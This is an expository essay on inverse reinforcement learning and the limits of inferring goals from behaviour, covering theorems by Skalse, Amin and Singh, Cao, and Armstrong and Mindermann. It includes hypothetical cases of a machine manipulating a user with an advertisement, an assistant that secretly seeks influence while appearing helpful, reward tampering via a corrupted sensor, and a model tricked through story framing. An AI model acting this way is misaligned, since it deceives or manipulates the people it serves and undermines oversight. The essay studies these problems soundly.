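Suppose the lever is now adjusted so that X comes up only 10 per cent of the time. The first agent's expected reward is still 1, but the second's is now 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.4. If both are offered a safe option worth 0, the first should pull the lever and the second should take the safe option. A machine that had watched one agent but inferred the other's rewards would therefore recommend the wrong choice.

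The second agent's rewards need not be 4 and −2. Values of 127.25 and −125.25 also average 1 under the old odds, but they average −100 under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose odds have changed, and any target average, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that average under the new odds. The old odds impose one equation on the rewards for the possible outcomes and the target imposes another. Because the two sets of odds differ, some rewards satisfy both equations.

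The theorem allows enormous rewards. If the observer instead knows that X and Y are each worth between −5 and 5, the new average must lie between −2.2 and 4.2. That range includes both positive and negative numbers, so it still doesn't settle whether to pull the lever.

This ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action, because then there is nothing to redistribute. Many papers assume this for convenience, but agents often care about the outcome too. People who buy lottery tickets, for example, care which number comes up. The practical remedy is to offer the agent X for certain and see whether it accepts.

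### Harmless for what?

Whether a gap matters depends on what someone wants to do with the reward function. With the data again as a function $f$ of the reward, Skalse and colleagues treat the intended use as a second function, $g$. The data are good enough for the use if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Any two reward functions that the data can't distinguish must lead to the same result. The table gives the theorems for unlimited data. The last column follows from them, assuming the discount factor stays the same.

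| Data | What stays open | Enough to plan well in the same environment? | Enough in a changed one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any rewards that keep the same actions optimal | Yes | No |
| Noisily rational policy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Not if the odds of outcomes change |
| Paths of a perfect planner | As for optimal actions, and far more in states it never visits | Yes, from the same starting points | No |
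| Paths of a noisily rational agent | Shaping, redistribution and anything the agent cannot reach | Yes, from the same starting points | Not if the odds change or new places open up |
| Noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible moves | Yes | Yes, unless impossible moves become possible |

A perfect planner's paths barely constrain the rewards it assigns to places it never visits. They rule out only rewards high enough that the planner would have gone there. A noisily rational agent eventually tries every action in every place it can reach, so its paths reveal its whole policy in those places.

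The last row concerns a person who compares two short pieces of behaviour and says which is better. This method reveals a lot about the reward function because one piece can be a single move and the other can be nothing. If the person prefers the move with probability $p$, its reward is $\lambda \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so a move preferred 73 per cent of the time has a reward of about 1 when $\lambda = 1$. A person who never erred would reveal less. For example, someone who always prefers cake to bread, and bread to nothing, has not shown whether they would swap the bread for a 50 per cent chance of cake. The extra information comes entirely from the assumed pattern of errors, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

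For planning in a fixed environment, then, most of the ambiguity is harmless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that if the environment and discount factor stay the same, every reward function that fits a noisily rational policy gives the same difference in value between any two plans. This includes the reward function of the strange agent that likes its habits for their own sake. But for someone who asks what an agent wants, $g$ is the reward itself, so every ambiguity matters, except perhaps the choice of units.

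### Moving the walls

The ambiguity comes from observing behaviour in only one environment, so the obvious thing to try is observing it in another. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that, within a single environment, the ambiguity remains even when a person and a machine act together and the person can try to resolve the machine's uncertainty.

Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. They assume that the agent plans perfectly, that its rewards depend only on the state, and that the experimenter sees its whole policy each time. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the partner state, which shows which of the two it prefers. Each round eliminates half the candidates for best state, so with 1,000 states ten rounds find the best, and ten more find the worst. In every other state, the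 agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. By adjusting the odds to halve the range of possible rewards each time, the experimenter can estimate every state's reward to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in seven more rounds. The total is about 27 experiments. For $d$ states and precision $\varepsilon$, the number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

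Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has that much control over a real environment. They also study an experimenter who can only put up walls in a grid of 100 squares, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The best of the single-maze methods they tried still got some square wrong by more than 5. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case, and prove that this rule needs more mazes than the best possible strategy by only a logarithmic factor.

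For noisily rational agents, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

$$w(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\beta \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is the same in every state. (The marks over the letters refer to the second environment.) *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a plainer reading: identification fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same new reward. In the corridor this would take nine equations in six unknowns, which usually have only the trivial solutions. If the pair is value-distinguishing, the two policies fix the reward function up to adding a constant.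 They fix its scale too, because the known noise level supplies a unit. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments.

For example, suppose the kitchen door now opens only half the time when the dog pushes it from inside. Suppose also that rewards belong to actions, so the doorway dog gets its 10 for pushing whether or not the door opens. The garden dog still goes out and stays out, but the doorway dog, once outside, comes back in to push the door again. From the garden, that routine is worth about 24 to the doorway dog, while staying put is worth nothing. The two dogs now behave differently, whereas no amount of observation could tell them apart before the door began to stick.

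However, suppose the doorway dog gets its 10 only for getting through. The two dogs then behave alike again, however the doors are arranged, because potential shaping leaves rational behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to actions, whereas Skalse and colleagues let them depend on outcomes, which is why the first result sounds more hopeful than the second. An observer who doesn't know whether the dog enjoys pushing or getting through can't assume that the first result applies.

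We could tell even these two dogs apart by changing how much they care about the future. With $\beta = 0.5$, the garden dog loses 1 from a quick trip indoors and the doorway dog loses 5, so a noisy doorway dog would stray much less than a noisy garden dog. A deadline has a similar effect, because the future matters less as the end approaches. On the last step before the experiment ends, the garden dog loses 1 by leaving the garden and the doorway dog loses 10. Cao and colleagues prove that, with a deadline, one environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward up to a constant. For example, it is enough to watch the agent repeatedly over $d + 1$ steps if each action has only one possible outcome and the agent can stay at its starting point and reach every state from there within $d$ moves. The observer must also know how the agent values each state in which the experiment might end,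 because a doorway dog that also expected to lose 10 if time ran out while it was in the garden would behave like the garden dog again.

### The economists' anchor

Behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. Economists usually can't change the environment to learn more, so they have tended to assume the reward of one action in each state, known as an *anchor*. In his 1987 model of engine replacement, John Rust set the reward of one action to zero. Given the anchor, the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks, the choices determine every other reward. Kang credits this classical identification result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it in 2002.

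The inferred rewards depend heavily on the anchor. If an economist watching the dogs assumes that staying put is worth nothing, only the doorway dog's rewards fit the behaviour, even if the animal is the garden dog. The economist's forecasts would still be right for the same house, but applying the same action rewards to a house with a sticky door would produce wrong forecasts, and the economist could not have detected the problem from the first house's data. Anchors are most defensible when there is outside evidence about the action, such as a price or records of how patients fare under standard care.

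### Choosing environments when demonstrations are expensive

These theorems assume that the observer knows whole policies exactly. Real demonstrations are limited and often hard to obtain, so it matters which environments are used first. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a learner choose environments from a fixed list and request demonstrations in them. The learner first goes through the list in order. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter in at least one environment on the list.

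They measure success by how much worse the learned reward is than the true one when a machine uses it to plan, in the worst environment on the list. After $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations, ignoring logarithms, this loss is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}$$

where $d_U$ counts the independent features of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar count adjusted for noise. Doubling the demonstrations therefore roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, so adding redundant environments does little harm. The proof assumes that the expert is noisily rational with a known noise level and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also limits how many demonstrations each round can usefully contain.

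For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, which covers whatever matters in the new environment but made no difference to behaviour in any of the listed ones. As in the lever problem, reducing this term requires a better list of environments, because more demonstrations in the existing ones have no effect on it.

In tests with 100 small mazes, a version of the method without the warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. In another test, the learner saw 100 demonstrations from a varied set of environments and then faced 1,000 new ones. Its worst loss was 0.13 when the method chose the environments, compared with 0.20 for taking them in turn and 0.24 for staying in one, so about half of the single-environment loss remained. Choosing gave no advantage when all the available environments revealed the same things.

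The method often chose mazes with no solution. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a noisily rational expert wanders at random, which shows that it finds all the reachable squares equally good. Such a maze can therefore be more informative than one in which the expert goes straight to a goal.

### Does the reward supervene on the policies?

In a single environment without a deadline, a rational agent's reward function does not supervene on its policy. The garden dog and the doorway dog have the same policy but different rewards, and knowing that both are rational doesn't tell us which reward each has. The reward function does nearly supervene on the agent's policies across enough different environments. If two noisily rational agents have the same policies in all of those environments, and their rewards are assigned to actions, the rewards can differ only by a constant.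 For perfect planners with rewards assigned to states, the rewards can also differ in scale, provided that neither planner is indifferent to everything.

The exception is the dog rewarded for getting through the door. It behaves like the garden dog in every possible house, as long as both discount the future at the same rate. A realist about desires can still insist that the garden dog wants to be in the garden and the other dog wants to go into it. Dennett would presumably call this a tie between two interpretations. The realist's view is easier to believe here than it was for the two versions of Karl's generosity, because a change in patience would make the two dogs behave differently from each other.

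These results imply that agents that behave alike in every environment should have nearly the same reward, but only if the agents know how each environment works. They therefore don't cover the case of the two assistants with one policy, one of which cares about users while the other wants influence. The second assistant believes, whatever happens, that helping is the best route to influence. If it knew how each environment worked, it would stop helping wherever helping brought it no influence. An observer who can't assume accurate beliefs and a known planner has to infer the agent's beliefs and planner, as well as its reward, from the same behaviour.

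## What can be inferred when the agent may be irrational?

If an agent may be irrational in unknown ways, its behaviour alone does not rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in a few lines. They also argue that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, but this claim is more surprising and less certain.

The theorems about rational agents assume that the planner is perfect or makes mistakes in one known pattern. People make more varied mistakes. They forget things, hold false beliefs, plan only a few steps ahead and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. These errors also repeat, unlike random noise, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that someone who makes the same mistake every day wants the result.

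### Salad at home, cake at parties

Suppose Nora eats salad at home and cake at parties, although both foods are always available in both places. An observer knows this policy for certain and wants to know what Nora likes. The table gives five decompositions of her policy.

| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Nora | 1 for salad at home, 1 for cake at a party, otherwise 0 | Picks the food with the highest immediate reward |
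| Anti-greedy Nora | −1 for salad at home, −1 for cake at a party, otherwise 0 | Picks the food with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent Nora | 0 for everything | Eats salad at home and cake at parties, whatever the rewards |
| Weak-willed salad lover | 1 for salad anywhere, 0 for cake | Picks the best food at home but takes cake at parties, whatever the rewards |
| Dutiful cake lover | 1 for cake anywhere, 0 for salad | Picks the best food at parties but takes salad at home, whatever the rewards |

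All five decompositions fit Nora's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call ones like the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent decompositions *degenerate*. Anyone can construct them from the policy without learning anything about Nora. For example, greedy Nora's reward function is just a list of what she does. The salad lover and the cake lover are more believable, and the choice between them matters in practice because a machine that shopped for Nora would buy salad if she were the first and cake if she were the second.

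The same question arises with language models. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request when a user makes it directly, but complies when the request is part of a story. The model may care about preventing harm but be easy to fool, or it may care only about pleasing the user and have a trained reflex against certain phrases.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that

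$$p(R) = \pi$$

The proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Second, any planner that can produce $\pi$ does so for some reward function. A perfect planner can produce any policy, because every policy is optimal under some reward function like greedy Nora's. So no behaviour of Nora's could contradict the assumption that she is perfectly rational.

Suppose that in Nora's case all that matters about a reward function is which food it ranks higher in each place. There are then four possible rankings and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each ranking, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners and 4 × 256 = 1,024 pairs of a planner and a ranking. Watching Nora eliminates 768 of these pairs but leaves 64 for each ranking. If the observer initially considered all the pairs equally likely, each ranking has a probability of one quarter both before and after the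 observation.

More generally, the probability of seeing a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi|R) = \sum_p P(\pi|R,p)\,P(p)$$

The observer has to supply $P(p)$, the probability of each planner, before the behaviour can favour one reward function over another.

A behaviourist could fairly object to the planner in the proof, because a reward function that the planner ignores is arguably not a desire. The theorem also concerns mathematical functions, so it doesn't show that a real mind could embody every pair. But the behaviourist's objection doesn't help us choose between the salad lover and the cake lover, because each one's desire controls what she eats in one of the two places.

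Observing more environments need not help either. Amin and Singh's experimenter could discover a perfect planner's rewards by moving walls, because the planner stayed fixed and each new maze further constrained the rewards. When the planner is unknown, the observer can explain each new choice by revising the assumed planner instead. If Nora eats cake at a picnic, the observer can suppose that picnics weaken her will too. We can also treat all environments as parts of one large environment, and Theorem 1 then applies to everything Nora would ever do. More environments would help an observer who could assume that she makes the same kind of mistake everywhere, but behaviour cannot establish that assumption.

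*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers Amin and Singh's assumptions unlikely to hold for language model agents. Such an agent would have to plan perfectly and generalise perfectly to every new environment.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Someone who cannot identify Nora's reward function might look for a course of action that does fairly well under all the candidates. A theorem by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limits how well this can work. The theorem concerns machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's sensor and produces the maximum reward. If the robot knows nothing about how the signal goes wrong, it can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or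 the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to value learning, where an unknown planner takes the place of the faulty sensor.

The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. If any reward function might be the true one, then for every policy $\pi$ that the machine could follow,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

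In other words, the machine's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst outcome that any policy could bring about.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let $R^- = 1 - R$. Suppose that over $t$ steps the machine earns a total of $G$ under $R$, where the best possible total is $M$ and the worst is $m$. The two rewards add up to 1 at every step, so under $R^-$ the machine earns $t - G$ and the best possible total is $t - m$. Therefore

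$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R^-) = (M - G) + (G - m) = M - m$$

At least one of the two regrets must be half of $M - m$ or more, and $M - m$ is the largest regret possible under $R$. Choosing the $R$ with the largest $M - m$ gives the theorem.

Suppose a machine cooks for Nora for ten days, and each meal is worth 1 if it is the food she likes and 0 otherwise. Serving salad every day loses nothing if she loves salad and 10 if she loves cake. Serving each food five times loses 5 either way, and no other plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the result with a world of two states, where the machine's best worst-case plan is to alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value. Letting Nora choose would not be safer in the worst case, because a cake lover who eats salad out of duty would eat it at home every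 day.

The bound concerns only the worst case, so we can't infer from it how much a machine would probably lose. It also gives full weight to reward functions that nobody would take seriously. A conference reviewer of a draft by Armstrong and Mindermann thought this part added little to the earlier theorem, and that the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

### Looking for the simplest explanation

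Results like Theorem 1 are known as "no free lunch" theorems, and they usually no longer apply once we assume that simple hypotheses are more likely. For example, if every continuation of 010101 is equally likely, no prediction of the next digit is better than any other, but if simple patterns are more likely, 0 is a good guess. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that such an assumption gives learners an advantage, though possibly a small one. So we might hope that the simplest decomposition of Nora's policy is the right one.

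Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A list of a million coin toss results almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list would print it.

Now suppose we have a program for any decomposition $(p, R)$ of Nora's policy. A few short additions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *basic operations*, turn it into a program for a degenerate one:

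- Applying the planner to the reward function recovers the policy, $\pi = p(R)$.
- A planner $p_\pi$ that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero, gives indifferent Nora.
- A reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever $\pi$ does and 0 to everything else, together with the greedy planner, gives greedy Nora.
- Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner gives anti-greedy Nora. The reversed planner $-p$ treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, so $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$ and the policy stays the same.

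None of these operations needs much code. The greedy planner, for example, only has to loop through the available actions and remember the best so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if going from any decomposition to a degenerate one, or reversing both signs, never lengthens the shortest program by more than $c$. Proposition 7 follows. Writing $K$ for complexity, every decomposition $(p, R)$ of $\pi$ satisfies

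$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

The same inequality holds for the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions. It applies even when $(p, R)$ is the simplest decomposition, so the complexity of the degenerate decompositions is at most $c$ above the minimum. If the simplest decomposition of a real person took a million bits and $c$ were 500, each degenerate decomposition would take at most 1,000,500 bits.

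The pairs $(-p, -R)$ and $(p, R)$ differ in complexity by at most $c$ (Proposition 8). The weak-willed salad lover therefore has a counterpart of about the same complexity who dislikes salad. At home this counterpart always picks the food she likes less, and at parties she takes cake.

However, a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a decomposition 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less likely. Occam's razor could therefore still pick out the decomposition we want if it were the shortest, even by a small margin. It would have more trouble ruling out the reversed version, which need not be any longer. To reverse a decomposition, a programmer only has to write "lowest" instead of "highest" in the planner and change the signs in the list of tastes.

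### The step that nobody has proved

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor leads us astray depends on their Conjecture 9, that a decomposition people would find reasonable is not close to the simplest. They describe their case for it as mostly qualitative. A formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem, because an algorithm could then search for the most reasonable decomposition.

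The first argument is that human error is very complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition has to imply how large this mistake is for each product and each person. The degenerate decompositions contain no such detail, because they describe Nora as either never making a mistake (greedy) or always doing the worst thing available (anti-greedy).

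People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, they disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition of Nora's policy would therefore contain information about whoever judged her as well as about Nora. Philosophers and economists have studied rationality for a very long time without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

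One objection is that the shortest program for Nora's policy may contain her true planner and reward function. A program for indifferent Nora would then need them to generate the policy, plus extra code to hide them. The true decomposition would be slightly simpler, so Occam's razor would select it. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with this. The complexity of human error is too, because a complicated decomposition could still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour.

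The same critic can add that the argument would also count against Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. Someone could instead propose that the universe began as an empty void, with one law that lists everything that then happened. Few people think this possibility discredits Occam's razor in physics, or that the lack of a finished theory shows that no simple laws exist.

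Rival physical theories, though, usually predict different results for some experiment, so more data can help to choose between them. Nora's decompositions make the same predictions about what she would do in every situation and differ only in what her planner would do with another reward function. If the weak-willed salad lover came to prefer cake, she would eat cake at home as well, whereas indifferent Nora would keep eating salad there whatever she came to like. But if Nora did start eating cake at home, an observer couldn't tell whether her tastes or her planner had changed.

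Armstrong and Mindermann's best reply to the critic is that a reasonable decomposition specifies both what Nora does and which of her actions are mistakes. It must therefore be more complex than the policy unless a short program can compute the mistakes from the policy, and nobody has found such a program. The critic can fairly answer that this assumes the point in dispute, since the shortest program for the policy might already contain the information about mistakes. The reviewer who asked for more rigorous support for this step found the explanation convincing, though it is not a proof.

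The conjecture is probably true of people. Evolution did not build the brain from a goal and a separate planner, so the shortest description of a person's behaviour is more likely to describe how neurons connect and learn. A reasonable decomposition into goal and planner would then need extra code for every judgement about what counts as an error. Occam's razor might work better on a traditional chess program, whose programmers wrote a search routine and a separate rule for scoring positions. Language models seem closer to people, because nobody wrote their goals and planning as separate parts.

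### Other ways to measure simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" prints the reasonable decomposition of Nora's policy and every other decomposition takes a very long program. For any two languages, an object's complexity can differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large for some pairs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The c-reasonable condition covers only the basic operations, and a person still has to decide which values of $c$ are small enough.

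In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because false hypotheses make wrong predictions and are ruled out. But all the decompositions of Nora's policy fit all the data, so more data never weakens an initial preference for one of them. A designer could choose a language that describes human psychology briefly, but that would only move the assumptions about Nora into the language.

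Armstrong and Mindermann show that also penalising slow programs doesn't exclude indifferent Nora, whose planner ignores the reward and runs the policy once. The penalty could count against greedy Nora, because to choose among 1,000 actions her planner has to check the reward for each one, and each check of $R_\pi$ runs the whole policy. But if planners can read the reward function's code, the penalty doesn't exclude greedy Nora either, because her planner can detect that the code just encodes the policy and run the policy once.

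Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because greedy Nora has a very simple planner and indifferent Nora has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude both Noras but allow mixtures, such as a Nora who is indifferent at home and greedy at parties.

Machine-learning engineers use many other methods to discourage complicated models. In a note on an essay by Armstrong, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to these methods. He still takes the proof as a sign that they would also fail.

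A reader of the same essay objected that a few obvious facts rule out the strangest decompositions. Someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, is probably not trying to do the worst thing possible. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but replied that a great many others remain, and that by the time the designers had excluded enough of them, they would have specified the right one by hand. The reader doubted that so much detail was necessary. This example seems to be a good reason to reject anti-greedy Nora, though only because we assume that people usually do better than the worst thing possible, and it doesn't help us choose between the salad lover and the cake lover.

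### When the choice makes a difference

The decompositions predict the same behaviour, so a caterer deciding how much cake to order can use any of them. But they lead to different decisions when someone tries to give Nora what she wants or to judge whether she is making a mistake.

Manipulation is an important example. Suppose a machine could show Nora an advertisement that would make her buy a milkshake every day. She might then be acting rationally on a new taste for milkshakes, or the advertisement might have overridden her tastes without changing them. Even her full policy, which includes what she does after seeing the advertisement, fits both explanations.

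Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine might choose to manipulate her even if it was nearly certain that this would override her preferences. Suppose Nora gets 0.5 a day if the machine leaves her alone. After the advertisement, she would get 1 a day if she really wanted milkshakes and 0.499 if she did not. A machine that put the chance of a real desire at only 1 per cent would expect

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.499 \approx 0.504$$

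This is more than 0.5, so the machine would show the advertisement. It also chooses which advertisement to show, so it can look for one that creates an apparent desire it can satisfy very easily.

Armstrong's essay describes a simpler agent whose entire algorithm is known. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until the outsider flips it back, and so on. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants to press the second and the switch frees it from some constraint. Or perhaps the switch changes what it wants. We can't tell which of these is right from the algorithm alone.

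Armstrong concludes from such cases that neither humans nor any other agents have values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. This goes further than Theorem 1, which shows only that behaviour leaves values underdetermined. Showing that they are indeterminate would require a separate argument.

*Learning values, or defining them?* illustrates the difference with two questions. One is whether a teapot is drifting between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has a definite answer even if nobody ever finds it. The other is whether Argentina properly beat England at the 1986 World Cup, after Diego Maradona scored with his hand. The answer to that depends on what one means by winning. The essay argues that researchers often treat a person's reward function as a fact to be discovered, like the teapot's location, when all they have is a procedure whose output they call the person's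 values, so they should ask whether the procedure is a good definition. This is useful advice even for a realist, who can't compare the output with the true reward function either. But if there is a fact about what Nora wants, a procedure can get it wrong even if it is a convenient definition.

### A robot that only twitches

Shah has made a related point about utility functions. As AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts, Shah starts from the observation that any behaviour, even a creature's random twitching, maximises expected utility for some utility function. To construct one, let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the next action:

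$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum. The reward function is the same as greedy Nora's, except that it can depend on the whole past. Shah assumes a perfect planner and varies only the utility function, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann vary both.

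Shah was answering people who inferred from *coherence arguments* that advanced AI would pursue goals in the world, perhaps dangerously. These arguments suggest that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out by its own standards, so a very capable AI should look as if it maximises expected utility. But a twitching robot also maximises a utility function, so inferring goals in the world requires a further premise. Advanced AI may still have goals, since developers may well train systems to bring about particular outcomes.

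The claim that an agent maximises a utility function is less empty if we limit what the function can depend on. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It ends up with the apple it started with and is three pennies poorer. If it cares only about its fruit and its money, and prefers more money, no utility function makes these trades rational. If it can also care about its history, the trades may be rational because it enjoys trading. An observer who calls them a mistake has assumed that the agent cares only about what it ends up with.

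AI Impacts replies that coherence arguments still imply a pressure on agents towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that cares about certain things does best by giving them consistent numerical values and maximising the expected total. This is a good reason to expect an agent that already cares about outcomes to pursue them more consistently over time, but an observer can't infer from it which outcomes those are.

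### How people read each other

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Most of Nora's friends would probably say that she likes cake and is trying to eat healthily. If behaviour is compatible with any goal, this agreement needs an explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Since people do reach similar conclusions about what others want, they must share normative assumptions as well as a preference for simplicity. Such judgements feel easy, as recognising a face does, because the brain does the difficult work without our noticing. Programmers find that work very hard to reproduce.

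This reply explains the agreement well. If Lewis is right that common sense gives "desire" its meaning, someone who took anti-greedy Nora seriously would have misunderstood what wanting is. But common sense would still leave room for dispute about the salad lover and the cake lover.

Some of the agreement may concern only what people will do. Predicting someone's actions is weak evidence that we have understood their values, since different decompositions can predict the same actions. Readers of Armstrong's essay disagreed about how far the agreement extends. One thought that people usually read each other's intentions correctly, and that markets and relationships depend on this. Another thought that it works mainly because people spend their time with others like themselves. People may also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. For example, if Nora's relatives all disapprove of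 cake, they may all conclude that she is weak-willed when she eats it at parties.

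## Which added assumptions make goals inferable, and what if they are wrong?

An observer can infer goals from behaviour by assuming something about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such an assumption, any goal fits any behaviour. Stronger assumptions give more definite answers but are less likely to be true of real people. A wrong assumption may do no harm, or it may lead the observer to infer the opposite goal.

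The strongest common assumption is that people plan perfectly, so every action is the best means to something they want. On this view, someone who never wears a seat belt must see some benefit in going without, and someone who misses a flight must have had a reason to miss it. Even with this assumption, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

Noisy rationality is a weaker assumption that works well for slips, such as pressing the wrong button in a lift. It works badly for mistakes that people make in the same direction every time, such as procrastination.

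### A student who puts off her essays

Suppose Mina has an essay due every Monday night. Writing it on Sunday costs her 6 units of effort, and writing it on Monday costs 9, because she has to stay up late. The grade arrives a week later and is worth 20 to her. Sunday is therefore the better day, with a total of 14 against 11. But Mina gives everything that happens after today only half its proper weight, and doesn't foresee that she will do the same tomorrow. On Sunday, her options look like this:

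$$\text{write now: } -6 + 0.5 \times 20 = 4 \qquad \text{wait: } 0.5 \times (-9 + 20) = 5.5$$

If she also chooses a little randomly, with a noise level of $\lambda = 1$, she writes on Sunday 18 per cent of the time. On Monday, writing looks worth −9 + 10 = 1 and giving up is worth 0, so she writes 73 per cent of the time.

Now suppose a machine watches Mina for years, learns these percentages exactly and assumes that she is noisily rational with $\lambda = 1$. Let $g$ be the value of the grade, and let $c_S$ and $c_M$ be the costs of writing on Sunday and Monday. The machine reasons that

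$$g - c_M = \log\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1 \qquad (g - c_S) - (g - c_M) = \log\frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx -1.5$$

So the machine infers that writing the essay is worth 1 to her on Monday and −0.5 on Sunday, when the true figures are 11 and 14. It ranks the days in the wrong order and infers that she barely cares about the essay. If it ran her calendar, it would schedule the writing for Monday night. If her tutor offered her a small credit worth 5 to skip the essay, it would accept. More observation wouldn't help, because the machine already has complete information about her behaviour.

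### Naming the bias

The obvious remedy is to include procrastination in the machine's model of the person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for an approximation of *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. For instance, if a reward $t$ days away keeps $1/(1 + 0.2t)$ of its value, the $110 and $100 offers are worth 15.3 and 14.3 at the start, but 91.7 and 100 on the thirtieth day. A person who discounted by the same factor for each day of delay would never switch like this.

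If a machine is given that the grade is worth 20 to Mina and that she halves the weight of everything after today, it infers her true costs of 6 and 9. Any assumed weight between about 0.14 and 0.91 puts the two costs in the right order. With a weight of 0.6, for example, the machine infers costs of 8.1 and 11, which are too high but correctly ordered.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found something similar in simulations. When the simulated person had some other bias, assuming noisy rationality made the inferred rewards much worse, both in randomly generated problems and in a driving task. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

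Assuming the wrong type of bias can lead to wrong inferences about goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. A machine that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

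### Planning only part of the way

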